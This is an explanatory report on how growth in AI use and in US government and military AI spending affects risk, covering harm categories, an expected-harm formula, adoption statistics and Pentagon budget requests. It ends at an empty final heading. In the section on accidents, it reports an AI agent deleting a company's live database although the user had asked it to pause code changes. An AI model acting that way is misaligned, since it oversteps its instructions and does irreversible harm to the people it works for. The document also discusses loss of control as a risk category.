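# Growth in AI Deployment and in Government and Military AI Spending, and Its Effect on Risk

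## What does it mean for AI growth to shift the balance of risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work such as writing, programming, recognising images and steering vehicles. AI deployment, meaning the use of these systems as distinct from their development, has spread quickly. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that 53% of the population adopted generative AI, which produces text, images and code, within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Governments are also committing more public money to AI, and in the United States most of that money goes to the military. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this growth makes serious harm more likely.

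They disagree partly because growth can both raise and lower risk. More systems in use mean more occasions for something to go wrong, but growth also brings revenue and budgets that can pay for testing, and it gives defenders better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of Google, which has built language models into the software it uses to look for flaws in open-source code, so that programmers can fix them before attackers find them. Attackers can use the same kind of model to look for flaws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare, leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

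The disagreement over military AI is blunter. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a debate in which both teams accepted that the United States should develop AI quickly. One team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, and the other that rapid acceleration would itself lead to escalation.

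The *balance of risk* is how the factors that make serious harm from AI more likely or more severe compare with those that make it less likely or less severe. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so a change in either can shift the balance. Establishing a shift requires comparing new dangers with new safeguards, because a list of either alone is not enough.

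### Four kinds of harm

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes using AI. Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior officials and gain access to accounts, secrets or money, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference.

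An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended. Qiao and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools, largely unsupervised) deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The coding platform then hurried to separate the databases that agents could experiment on from businesses' live databases.

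*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. It needs its own category because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, it can happen when no one misuses AI and no system malfunctions. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one prominent but contested reading, this helped to cause the First World War and to widen it. In their AI example, better data analysis lets one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. The second state fears that it could no longer strike back after an attack, so it has a reason to act early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

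*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The deleted database was an accident rather than a loss of control, because people could step in afterwards. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. That judgement is now a year old, and the field changes quickly.

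Researchers disagree about how much weight to give loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurement settled which. Better measurement will not remove the risk of nuclear war, however. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the step from "speculative" to "low priority". On this narrow point the objection seems right, because a danger with a one-in-ten chance of being real should still get a tenth of the weight it would get if it were certainly real.

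### A simple accounting

For accidents at least, a short formula keeps the argument honest:

expected harm = amount of use × failures per use × harm per failure

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Uses per year | Failures per use | Harm per failure | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Use doubles, failures per use halve | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
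| The same, but with higher-stakes tasks | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

In the second row, the technology is twice as reliable, but the public is no safer because there are still 100 failures a year. In the third row, reliability has improved just as much, but expected harm is five times what it was. For expected harm to stay the same, failures per use must fall by a factor equal to the growth in use multiplied by the growth in harm per failure. If use doubles and harm per failure rises fivefold, failures per use must fall tenfold.

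The balance of risk can shift even if only a few tasks change. Suppose 1% of the uses in the second row, or 20,000, move to work where a failure costs $1 million. The other 99% produce 99 failures a year and $99,000 of harm. The 1% produce one failure a year on average, which costs about ten times as much as all the others combined. This is a reason to distrust an average failure rate across all uses of AI.

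The formula has weaknesses. Its three terms affect one another, since heavy use exposes faults that engineers then fix, while dependence on a system makes each failure more harmful. For misuse, "use" has to mean attempts, and "failure" an attempt that the safeguards did not stop. The formula hardly applies to escalation, because no one can count the uses of a strategic situation. A clean record over a few years is also weak evidence about rare, enormous harms, though it can be good evidence about common ones. If a disaster has a one-in-twenty chance each year, the chance of five years without one is 77%. If the yearly chance doubles to one in ten, five years without a disaster are still more likely than not, at 59%.

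### Three routes from growth to risk

Growth directly increases use, the first term of the formula. Evidence of a shift towards danger would be failure counts, sorted by severity, that rise at least as fast as use, or a move of AI into tasks where errors do more harm. Qiao and colleagues describe such a move, from supplying information to supporting decisions and then to carrying out tasks. Serious failures that hold steady or decline while use grows would be evidence of the opposite shift. Raw incident counts are not enough to show either shift, because they also rise when more people report incidents. An assessment also has to compare AI with what it replaced, which is the idea behind marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what existing technology already posed. If AI takes over a job that overworked people did badly, AI failures rise but total harm may fall.

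The effect on risk depends largely on how soon organisations give AI systems consequential work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to wait until a system has proved reliable in less critical settings, which would keep the harm per failure from rising quickly. The AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

**Stronger competition.** Growth can also change what rivals do. In the study of war, an *arms race* is a build-up in which rivals increase their military power in response to one another. Two states that both buy more weapons for domestic reasons, such as supporting an industry, are not in an arms race. A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Both sides may end up less secure than they began, even if neither wants a conflict.

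*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) follows the political scientist Michael Wallace in excluding domestic causes from the definition of an arms race, and takes the idea of the security dilemma from Robert Jervis. One can occur without the other. For example, a state that automates more of its military decisions to keep pace with a faster opponent may be caught in a security dilemma without any unusual jump in spending. Scharre notes that making a rival less secure can also do good by strengthening deterrence and so reducing the risk of aggression, and the harm from a build-up comes from how the rival reacts.

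Evidence that competition is raising risk would show governments or companies changing their behavior in response to rivals. For example, one might bring forward a release or drop a test, and cite a competitor's progress as the reason in its own documents. If budgets grow for reasons that have little to do with rivals, and testing continues as before, competition is adding little risk, however large the budgets are.

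In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and the case shows how hard it can be to judge the effect of competition on risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They treat the death as a product of competitive pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor find that less careful companies in the same industry did worse: Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise, another aggressive company, fell behind after losing its licence, and the cautious Waymo led. Both accounts can be true, since Uber suffered commercially after the death, and did so because everyone could see whose car was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that harm from social media is far harder to trace to a product. Their reassurance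 also does not extend to weapons, because they leave military AI out of their analysis, as do Qiao and colleagues.

AI growth could weaken or strengthen safety measures, meaning anything meant to lower risk from AI, such as testing, limits on use, audits, laws or treaties. The hopeful view, that growth strengthens them, has a basis in economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises two models, by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. As people grow richer, each further purchase adds less to their wellbeing, while staying alive matters as much as ever. At some point a wealthy society "pivots to safety" and accepts slower growth in return for better odds of survival.

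In Aschenbrenner's version, faster growth can raise the risk in each year and still lower the total, because society reaches the pivot sooner. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe over 40 years adds up to about 18%, whereas a 1% yearly risk over 15 years adds up to about 14%. But if the faster path takes 25 years to reach the pivot, the total is about 22%, which is higher than on the slower path. The argument depends on whether growth actually brings the safeguards forward, which has to be shown with evidence from outside the model.

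The evidence to look for is whether safety work keeps pace with AI growth. Completed tests before release, binding rules that survive lobbying and money for defences outside the AI companies would all suggest lower risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls for heavy investment in such defences. Skipped tests, repealed rules and less disclosure would suggest higher risk. The signs so far are mixed. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while Lynch reports that the average score on an index of how openly AI companies describe their models fell from 58 to 40 points in a year. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks".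 That signals an intention, but only the records of particular programmes can show whether testing was reduced.

### How US public money moves

Figures for US government spending on AI come from different stages of the spending process and can differ by a factor of ten or more. The steps below follow a guide to budgetary terms from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress impartial budget analysis.

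| Step | What happens | What a figure from this step means |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The administration asks Congress for money | An intention; no agency can spend it |
| Authorisation | Congress sets up or continues a programme by law | Permission, usually without money |
| Appropriation | Congress gives an agency authority to commit a sum | Money available |
| Obligation | The agency binds itself legally, for example by signing a contract | Money committed |
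| Payment (in budget documents, "outlay") | The agency pays what it owes | Money spent |

Discretionary funds, which include almost all defence spending, come through the yearly appropriations. Mandatory funds come from other laws, such as reconciliation bills, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. If Congress has not passed the regular appropriations bills when the fiscal year begins on 1 October, it can pass a stopgap law that typically funds agencies at the previous year's amounts. Money that an agency fails to commit within the allowed period usually expires.

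Money can move from one budget category to another between a request and a committee's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes nearly $69 billion in discretionary funds, which the administration had requested as one-time mandatory money. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the reason for the change as the need for steady yearly increases to make progress. Adding the request to the committee's bill counts that $69 billion twice, and the bill is only a proposal until it becomes law.

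Contract values can also be mistaken for spending. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Their obligated value, which the government has legally committed to pay, was $7.2 billion. Their potential value, the most it could pay if agencies used every option and order, was $91.8 billion. Either figure can appear in a headline as "AI spending", but neither is the amount the government has paid.

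Which step in the budget process matters depends on how the spending affects risk. A budget request doesn't deploy any systems, but a rival's planners can read it the day it is published and start to respond, so it may increase competition long before Congress acts. Obligations and payments are a better guide to how much AI is in use. At every step, the total is little help in judging safety without a figure for how much of it pays for testing.

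## How fast is AI use spreading, and where?

The amount of AI use is the first term in the formula for accidents, but nobody can observe it directly for the whole world. The closest substitute is Microsoft's estimate of the *diffusion rate*, the share of a population that uses AI in a given period. The estimate covers people aged 15 to 64 and counts only generative AI.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a worldwide rate of 15.1% in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The latest figure, for April to June 2026, is 18.8%, according to *The UAE Leads the World in Generative AI Use at 73.3%* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That is about a billion users, since the world has a little over five billion people in this age range.

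AI use spread faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but its growth was no longer accelerating by the spring. This holds whether each figure is read as an average over its period or as the rate at the end of it. The rate rose 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 1.0 in the second, but the 1.5-point rise compares a three-month period with a six-month one. If the figures are averages, the rate rose by about a third of a point per month in both steps, up from a fifth of a point per month during 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* instead treats a half-year figure as the rate at the end of the year. On that reading, growth reached half a point per month in early 2026 and then fell back to a third.

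AI use varies very widely between countries, which the world average doesn't show. The earliest figures in the table come from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where Microsoft's researchers set out their method, and the latest come from Al Bayan. The Global North broadly means the richer countries, and the Global South the poorer ones.

| Diffusion rate | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
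|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

News reports give different values for the UAE's latest figure. The Chinese news site Phoenix, in *Microsoft Report* (2026), gives 70.1%, while Al Bayan and a Thai news site, RYT9, in *Microsoft Reveals Global Gen AI Use Keeps Rising* (2026), give 73.3%. The higher figure is almost certainly right. Microsoft's report gives 70.1% for the previous quarter, so Phoenix probably repeated an old number. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) also describes the UAE as pulling further ahead of Singapore. That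 fits 73.3%, which would widen the UAE's lead from 6.7 points to 9.0, but not 70.1%, which would shrink it to 5.8.

The United States leads in building frontier models but ranks 21st in using them. South Korea climbed from 25th place to 12th in about a year, which Microsoft attributes to government policy, popular consumer features, and models that had become better at Korean. Japan's rate of AI use rose from 16.7% to 24.7% over the same period. Language seems to have mattered there too, because Japanese users no longer got a worse product. On one broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

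Misra and colleagues found that a country's AI use also correlates with its income per person, at 0.83. They saw hints of a ceiling, because AI use in most rich countries was between 25% and 45%. In the second quarter of 2026, however, Ireland, France and Norway were all above 49%.

### The gap between North and South

The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and the Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft describes adoption in the North as growing more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. But proportional growth was almost equal. The North's rate rose by 26% over that period and the South's by 24%, and the North's rate stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 times the South's throughout. When two groups grow by the same percentage from different starting levels, the gap in points always widens,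 so the wider gap is weak evidence that anything new is slowing adoption in the South.

Lack of internet access still limits AI use. About 90% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 66% in the Global South. Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access for which they had usable data, an average of 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% across the wider set of countries. Among people who were online, however, the rate was higher in the poorly connected countries, at 23% compared with 20%. In Zambia, 12% of the whole working-age population used AI, but 34% of those with internet access did. If that pattern holds, expanding internet access will add new AI users fairly quickly.

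The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak skills, management and institutions to the obstacles to AI adoption. Weak institutions also matter for risk, because a state that struggles to provide electricity or training will probably struggle to supervise AI once it arrives.

Cheap Chinese models have helped spread AI where American companies have few customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its models. Microsoft finds that DeepSeek's adoption is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and is growing across Africa, where partnerships with firms such as Huawei help it spread. Microsoft describes this as part of a race between the US and China to promote their national models, but it competes in that race itself, so its description deserves some caution.

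### How Microsoft makes the estimate

Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. It then scales the result up to a whole country:

diffusion rate = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × adjustment for mobile use

For the first term, Microsoft checks whether each user visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that a single visit is enough, so the measure counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with it all day. Microsoft excludes people with less than 90 minutes of tracked activity in a month, but that threshold covers all computer activity, not AI use specifically.

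Many people refuse to share their data, particularly in parts of Europe. Where fewer users than average share it, Microsoft mixes the country's own figure with the world average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average, each figure counts for half of the estimate. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls unusually high or low ones towards the world average.

The second term adjusts for people who have no computer. Microsoft estimates the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person and scales it from 0.1 for the worst-equipped country to 1 for a very well-equipped one. For the third term, it assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their internet use.

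A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions. Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users visit an AI tool and the device factor is 0.5. Microsoft would then estimate that 15% of people use AI on a computer. If phones carry as much internet traffic as computers, it would add another 15% for phones. It would then subtract 15% of 15%, or about 2%, for people expected to use AI on both, leaving roughly 28%. But people who use AI on one device are more likely than others to use it on a second. If the phone users and the computer users were all the same people, the true rate would be 15%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their method may count some people twice, but expect the overestimate to be slight.

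They also point out that the mobile adjustment does not affect the trends they observe on desktop computers. Changes over time within one country are therefore more trustworthy than the level in any one period. Because the method detects people visiting AI tools, it can miss software that calls an AI model without human involvement.

### Counting users in China and Russia

Microsoft receives limited telemetry from Russia and Iran and only partial telemetry from China. Misra and colleagues put AI use in Russia at 7.6%, below Pakistan's 9.7%, although more than nine in ten people in Russia are online. Russia's figure is hard to believe and probably reflects missing data more than low interest in chatbots.

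The country table puts AI use in China at 15.4%, an average over data going back to late 2024. A three-month average, which responds faster, rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025. Even with the method's thin data, China ranks as the largest AI market, with more than 195 million users.

China's official estimate is far higher than Microsoft's. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, estimated that more than 700 million people, over 50% of the population, used generative AI by mid-2026, as Wang (2026) reported in *China's Generative AI Users Exceed 700 Million*. A year of growth explains some of the difference, but surely not all of it. Chinese users rely heavily on phones, which Microsoft cannot observe well. Microsoft's list of tools also leaves out Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance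 and one of the most popular in China. However, the Chinese government has made wide adoption of AI a national policy and has an interest in reporting a high number.

The official count is probably closer to the number of people in China who have used AI at all, though it may be based on too broad a definition of use. China is usually considered part of the Global South. If Microsoft classifies it that way, the Chinese users missing from its count also make the North–South gap look bigger than it is.

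### Why other counts disagree

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, more than Microsoft's rate implies for all AI tools over three months. Some of OpenAI's users are younger than 15 or older than 64, and some people have more than one account. But OpenAI does not offer its products in mainland China, so its users hardly overlap with the 700 million in the Chinese count. Together, the two counts suggest that Microsoft's estimate of a billion users is too low, perhaps by several hundred million.

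Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). A monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one. Many people use both Gemini and ChatGPT, so adding the two companies' figures would count them twice.

The 53% adoption rate in Stanford's AI Index plausibly measures the share of people in the surveyed countries who have ever tried the technology. It can't be a share of the world's population, because that would mean more than four billion people, several times what any of the user counts support.

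Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ even more. The AI Index reports that 88% of organisations use AI, but the US Census Bureau finds that only a quarter of American businesses do, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Surveys like the one behind the 88% figure typically count an organisation if any of its functions uses AI, and large organisations have many functions. The Census Bureau's survey covers firms of all sizes, and most American firms are small. Use also varies by industry, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI.

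Japan has the same contrast between company and individual use. Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary claims that 87% of the large companies in the country's main share index use AI agents, according to the Japanese news site Cloud Watch (*87% of Nikkei 225 Companies Use AI Agents*, 2026). Yet only about a quarter of working-age people in Japan use generative AI. Both figures can be true, because a company can accurately say it uses AI even if most of its staff do not.

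*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Fewer than a third of the workers who use AI therefore use it daily. Most headline adoption figures do not separate these daily users from people who used a chatbot once.

### How much work AI is doing

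Software development has the best data on how heavily people use AI, because GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, records their activity. Microsoft reports that programmers sent code to GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, and created 45% more new projects. AI tools make it easy to produce many small changes, so uploads have grown faster than useful software, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

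The use of AI agents grew much faster. Pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) associated with agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many in ten months. The starting number was tiny, and no technology grows that fast for long. Microsoft notes that these requests represent only a fraction of the work people do with AI.

Later figures from Microsoft point the same way. In October 2026 the company reported that daily users of Copilot, its AI assistant, had grown more than fivefold (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows*, 2026). Some Copilot customers pay a fixed fee per employee plus a charge based on how much work the system does. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of customers paying this way rose by more than 75% in the quarter to September, and that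 GitHub customers more than doubled the credits they spend on agents. Microsoft's chief executive gave these figures to investors and could choose which ones to mention. But usage bills are harder to inflate than user counts, because customers have a reason to check them.

Zheng (2026) reports in *China's Generative AI Users Pass 700 Million! Latest Report Released* that the number of times people used general AI assistants and AI office tools more than doubled in a year, according to the official Chinese survey. China's computing capacity for AI grew by 177% in the year to June 2026.

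Revenue is a rough check on how much AI is being used, because customers seldom keep paying for a tool they have stopped using. Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed $37 billion in annualized revenue by early 2026, up 123%. That figure includes sales of computing power to other AI companies, so part of it reflects building new models rather than using them.

Private investment reflects what investors expect rather than present use. The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. In China, which started from a far lower base, Zheng reports 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone, or 182% of the total for all of 2025. The number of deals reached only 78% of the 2025 total, so the average deal more than doubled in size. These figures exclude government spending.

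### Which kind of growth is fastest?

The periods below differ, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| World diffusion rate (Microsoft) | First half of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 25% |
| Monthly users of Gemini | Year to October 2026 | 54% |
| Code uploads to GitHub | Year to first quarter of 2026 | 78% |
| Uses of AI assistants and office tools in China | Year to mid-2026 | Over 100% |
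| Microsoft's AI revenue | Year to early 2026 | 123% |
| Agents' pull requests on GitHub | May 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,700% |

The amount of work people give to AI is growing much faster than the number of people who use it, and work done by agents is growing fastest. Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where AI is unusually good and the records are unusually complete. Other occupations may be well behind.

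User growth at OpenAI, the largest provider, has probably passed its peak. Misra and colleagues cite 400 million ChatGPT users in February 2025. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports the figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that October, which implies a gain of about 50 million a month. From then until September 2026, the gain was about 33 million a month, even though OpenAI's later count covers all its products. Growth in Microsoft's worldwide figures has not slowed as clearly, perhaps because people in countries such as South Korea and Japan took up AI later.

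It is harder to tell whether the growth in depth is speeding up. Agents' pull requests multiplied by about 2.7 every three months until March 2026, while GitHub customers' spending on agents only "more than doubled" by the autumn. But the number of pull requests and the amount of spending aren't directly comparable, and a single pull request in September may involve far more work than one in March. Agents' work is probably still growing very fast, though perhaps by a smaller percentage than in their first year.

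The number of users is therefore a poor measure of the amount of use in the accident formula. If the number of users rises by 25% and each gives AI twice as much work, total use rises to 2.5 times its earlier level, and failures per use must fall by 60% to keep total failures constant. Agents also carry out many steps before anyone checks the result, so an early mistake can spread further than a wrong answer that a person reads and discards.

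## How much is the US government spending on AI?

The US government publishes no single total for its spending on AI. The closest substitutes are the contracts agencies have signed and the Pentagon's funding requests. Agencies committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in the two and a half years to March 2026. The Pentagon requested more than $100 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, but Congress will probably provide only a small part of that.

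### Contracts since 2016

The $7.2 billion figure comes from a series of studies by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Denford and colleagues have searched three times for federal contracts that mention AI, each time adding the new contracts since the last search.

| Contracts taking effect | Months | Number | Obligated value | Potential value | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
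| October 2016 to January 2022 | 63 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 20 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 30 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The study reports that obligated value rose by 966%, or nearly elevenfold, between the second batch and the third, but the third batch covers 1.5 times as many months. Commitments averaged about $0.05 billion a year in the first batch, $0.4 billion in the second and $2.9 billion in the third, so the annual rate rose about sevenfold between the last two.

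The same correction makes the earlier rise look much bigger. Obligated value rose by a factor of 2.6 between the first two batches, but the yearly rate rose by a factor of about eight, because the first batch covers more than five years. Yearly commitments grew by about 80% a year at first and by about 150% a year more recently, measured between the midpoints of the periods. Growth has sped up, but it was already fast before the current administration took office.

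The middle figure is less reliable than the others. The study counts 657 Pentagon contracts for 2024, but the 2024 batch contains only 489 contracts in total, so some of the 2024 numbers may include older contracts. If the $675 million includes the $261 million from the first batch, the yearly rate in the middle period was nearer $0.25 billion, and the rate has grown more than tenfold since. The latest rate would change little even if the $7.2 billion also includes all the earlier contracts, because agencies would still have been committing about $2.6 billion a year.

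Potential value has grown faster than obligated value, but it is a much weaker sign of use. Under many of these contracts, an agency agrees on a spending ceiling with a company, then places individually priced orders as needs arise. Denford and colleagues find that contracts of this type hold most of the potential value, which they attribute to a desire for flexibility to experiment. The government had committed 74% of the ceiling in the first batch but has committed only 8% in the third. Most of the $91.8 billion is therefore an option to buy, though a high ceiling does let an agency expand its use of AI quickly without negotiating a new contract.

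The Pentagon accounts for $90.7 billion of that potential value, or 98.9%, up from 95% in the second batch and 76% in the first. Denford and colleagues describe the Pentagon's latest increase as 1,605%, but their own dollar figures show a rise from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, which is about 2,000%. The Pentagon's share of the number of contracts is smaller, at 1,319 of 1,743, or 76%. A few contracts with very high ceilings can raise its share of potential value even if it buys little AI under them.

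A keyword search can both overstate and understate AI spending. It counts a large computing contract in full even if AI is a small part of the work, but it misses classified contracts, drones whose paperwork refers to "autonomy", and ordinary software with built-in AI. Officials and companies also now write "AI" where they might once have written "data analytics", which can inflate the measured growth. Actual spending is probably higher than the study finds, and has probably grown somewhat more slowly.

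Two industry categories, professional and technical services and information, account for 98% of the spending in the study, although many contracts have no category yet. This suggests that agencies are mostly buying software, research and advice, and little weapons hardware. Large companies now dominate by value, but 87% of suppliers hold only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues conclude that the government is still experimenting. That is a fair description of the money committed so far, but it fits the $91.8 billion in contract ceilings less well.

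Stanford's AI Index counts $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The Brookings series shows much less, under $1 billion committed up to September 2023. The AI Index covers extra years at both ends, but grants probably explain most of the difference. They fund a great deal of AI research at universities, and a search of contracts misses them. The AI Index is the better guide to total public support for AI, while the Brookings series is closer to what agencies are buying and runs into 2026.

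Neither source measures payments, which would be hard for anyone to measure at the Pentagon, the agency that matters most. The Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit and does not expect clean accounts before 2028, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

### What the Pentagon asked for

The administration requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it announced figures of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems (the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services) and about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon body for drones and other autonomous systems. The $58.5 billion included $46 billion for what the administration called a "sovereign AI arsenal".

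The two figures appear not to overlap. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, lists separate lines for AI infrastructure, two smaller AI programmes and a drone programme called Drone Dominance. Together they come to $102.5 billion.

| What the money would buy | Request |
|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure: computing centres and equipment | $46.0 billion |
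| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5 billion |
| Drone Dominance: unmanned systems for air, sea and land | $16.9 billion |
| Drone Dominance: defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Drone Dominance: supply and transport | $13.5 billion |
| Drone Dominance: software that lets systems work together | $4.5 billion |
| Drone Dominance: personnel, exercises and upkeep | $4.3 billion |
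| Total | $102.5 billion |

Drone Dominance, at $53.6 billion, evidently accounts for almost all the money requested for DAWG. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, puts the DAWG request at nearly $55 billion, with more than $53 billion to come through reconciliation. That leaves about $1 billion for the regular budget.

The $58.5 billion is harder to trace. The three AI lines in the overview add up to $48.9 billion. If the $58.5 billion includes all three, the remaining $9.6 billion presumably comes from the regular budget and pays for command systems and existing AI programmes. On that reading, the administration asked for roughly $113 billion in all, about 90% of it in mandatory funds.

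Much of the $102.5 billion is not for AI in any narrow sense. Computing, the AI projects and the software for coordinating drones come to $53.4 billion, just over half. The drone money also pays for leased supply depots, thousands of shipping containers and the protection of more than 250 sites against attack. Some of the drones may have little autonomy, and the overview does not separate autonomous weapons from drones flown by remote control. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

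Department of War offices have bought clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, one at a time and without connecting them, which the department considers wasteful. The $46 billion would replace these clusters with largely government-owned computing centres, some beside regional military headquarters in the United States and abroad, and smaller units in containers that can travel with troops. The pace-setting projects, which are closer to deployment, would automate work in intelligence reporting, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance.

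The Department of War calls Drone Dominance a "multi-year investment", although Congress would provide all the money in the 2027 budget. Comparing the full $53.6 billion with one year of earlier spending therefore exaggerates the growth. If the money were spread over four years, for example, it would come to $13.4 billion a year, which happens to equal the whole 2026 request for AI and autonomy. The overview doesn't say over what period the $46 billion would be spent, but large computing centres also take years to build.

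The two years are also hard to compare because officials drew the categories differently. The 2027 lines include computing centres and air defences but leave out some unmanned systems that appear elsewhere in the same document, such as $50 million for a crewless ship under naval spending. A separate $1 billion investment fund could also put money into AI hardware. The headlines imply an eightfold rise in requests, from $13.4 billion to about $113 billion, but the like-for-like increase is smaller.

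The request includes no separate figure for testing. The Department of War mentions testing in only one of the eight rows above, the software for systems that work together. Other Pentagon accounts also pay for testing, so the total may be large, but the request doesn't show whether testing would grow as fast as purchases. The $14.4 billion for defences is the clearest example of spending that could lower risk, since it would protect people and bases from drone attacks.

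### What Congress did with the request

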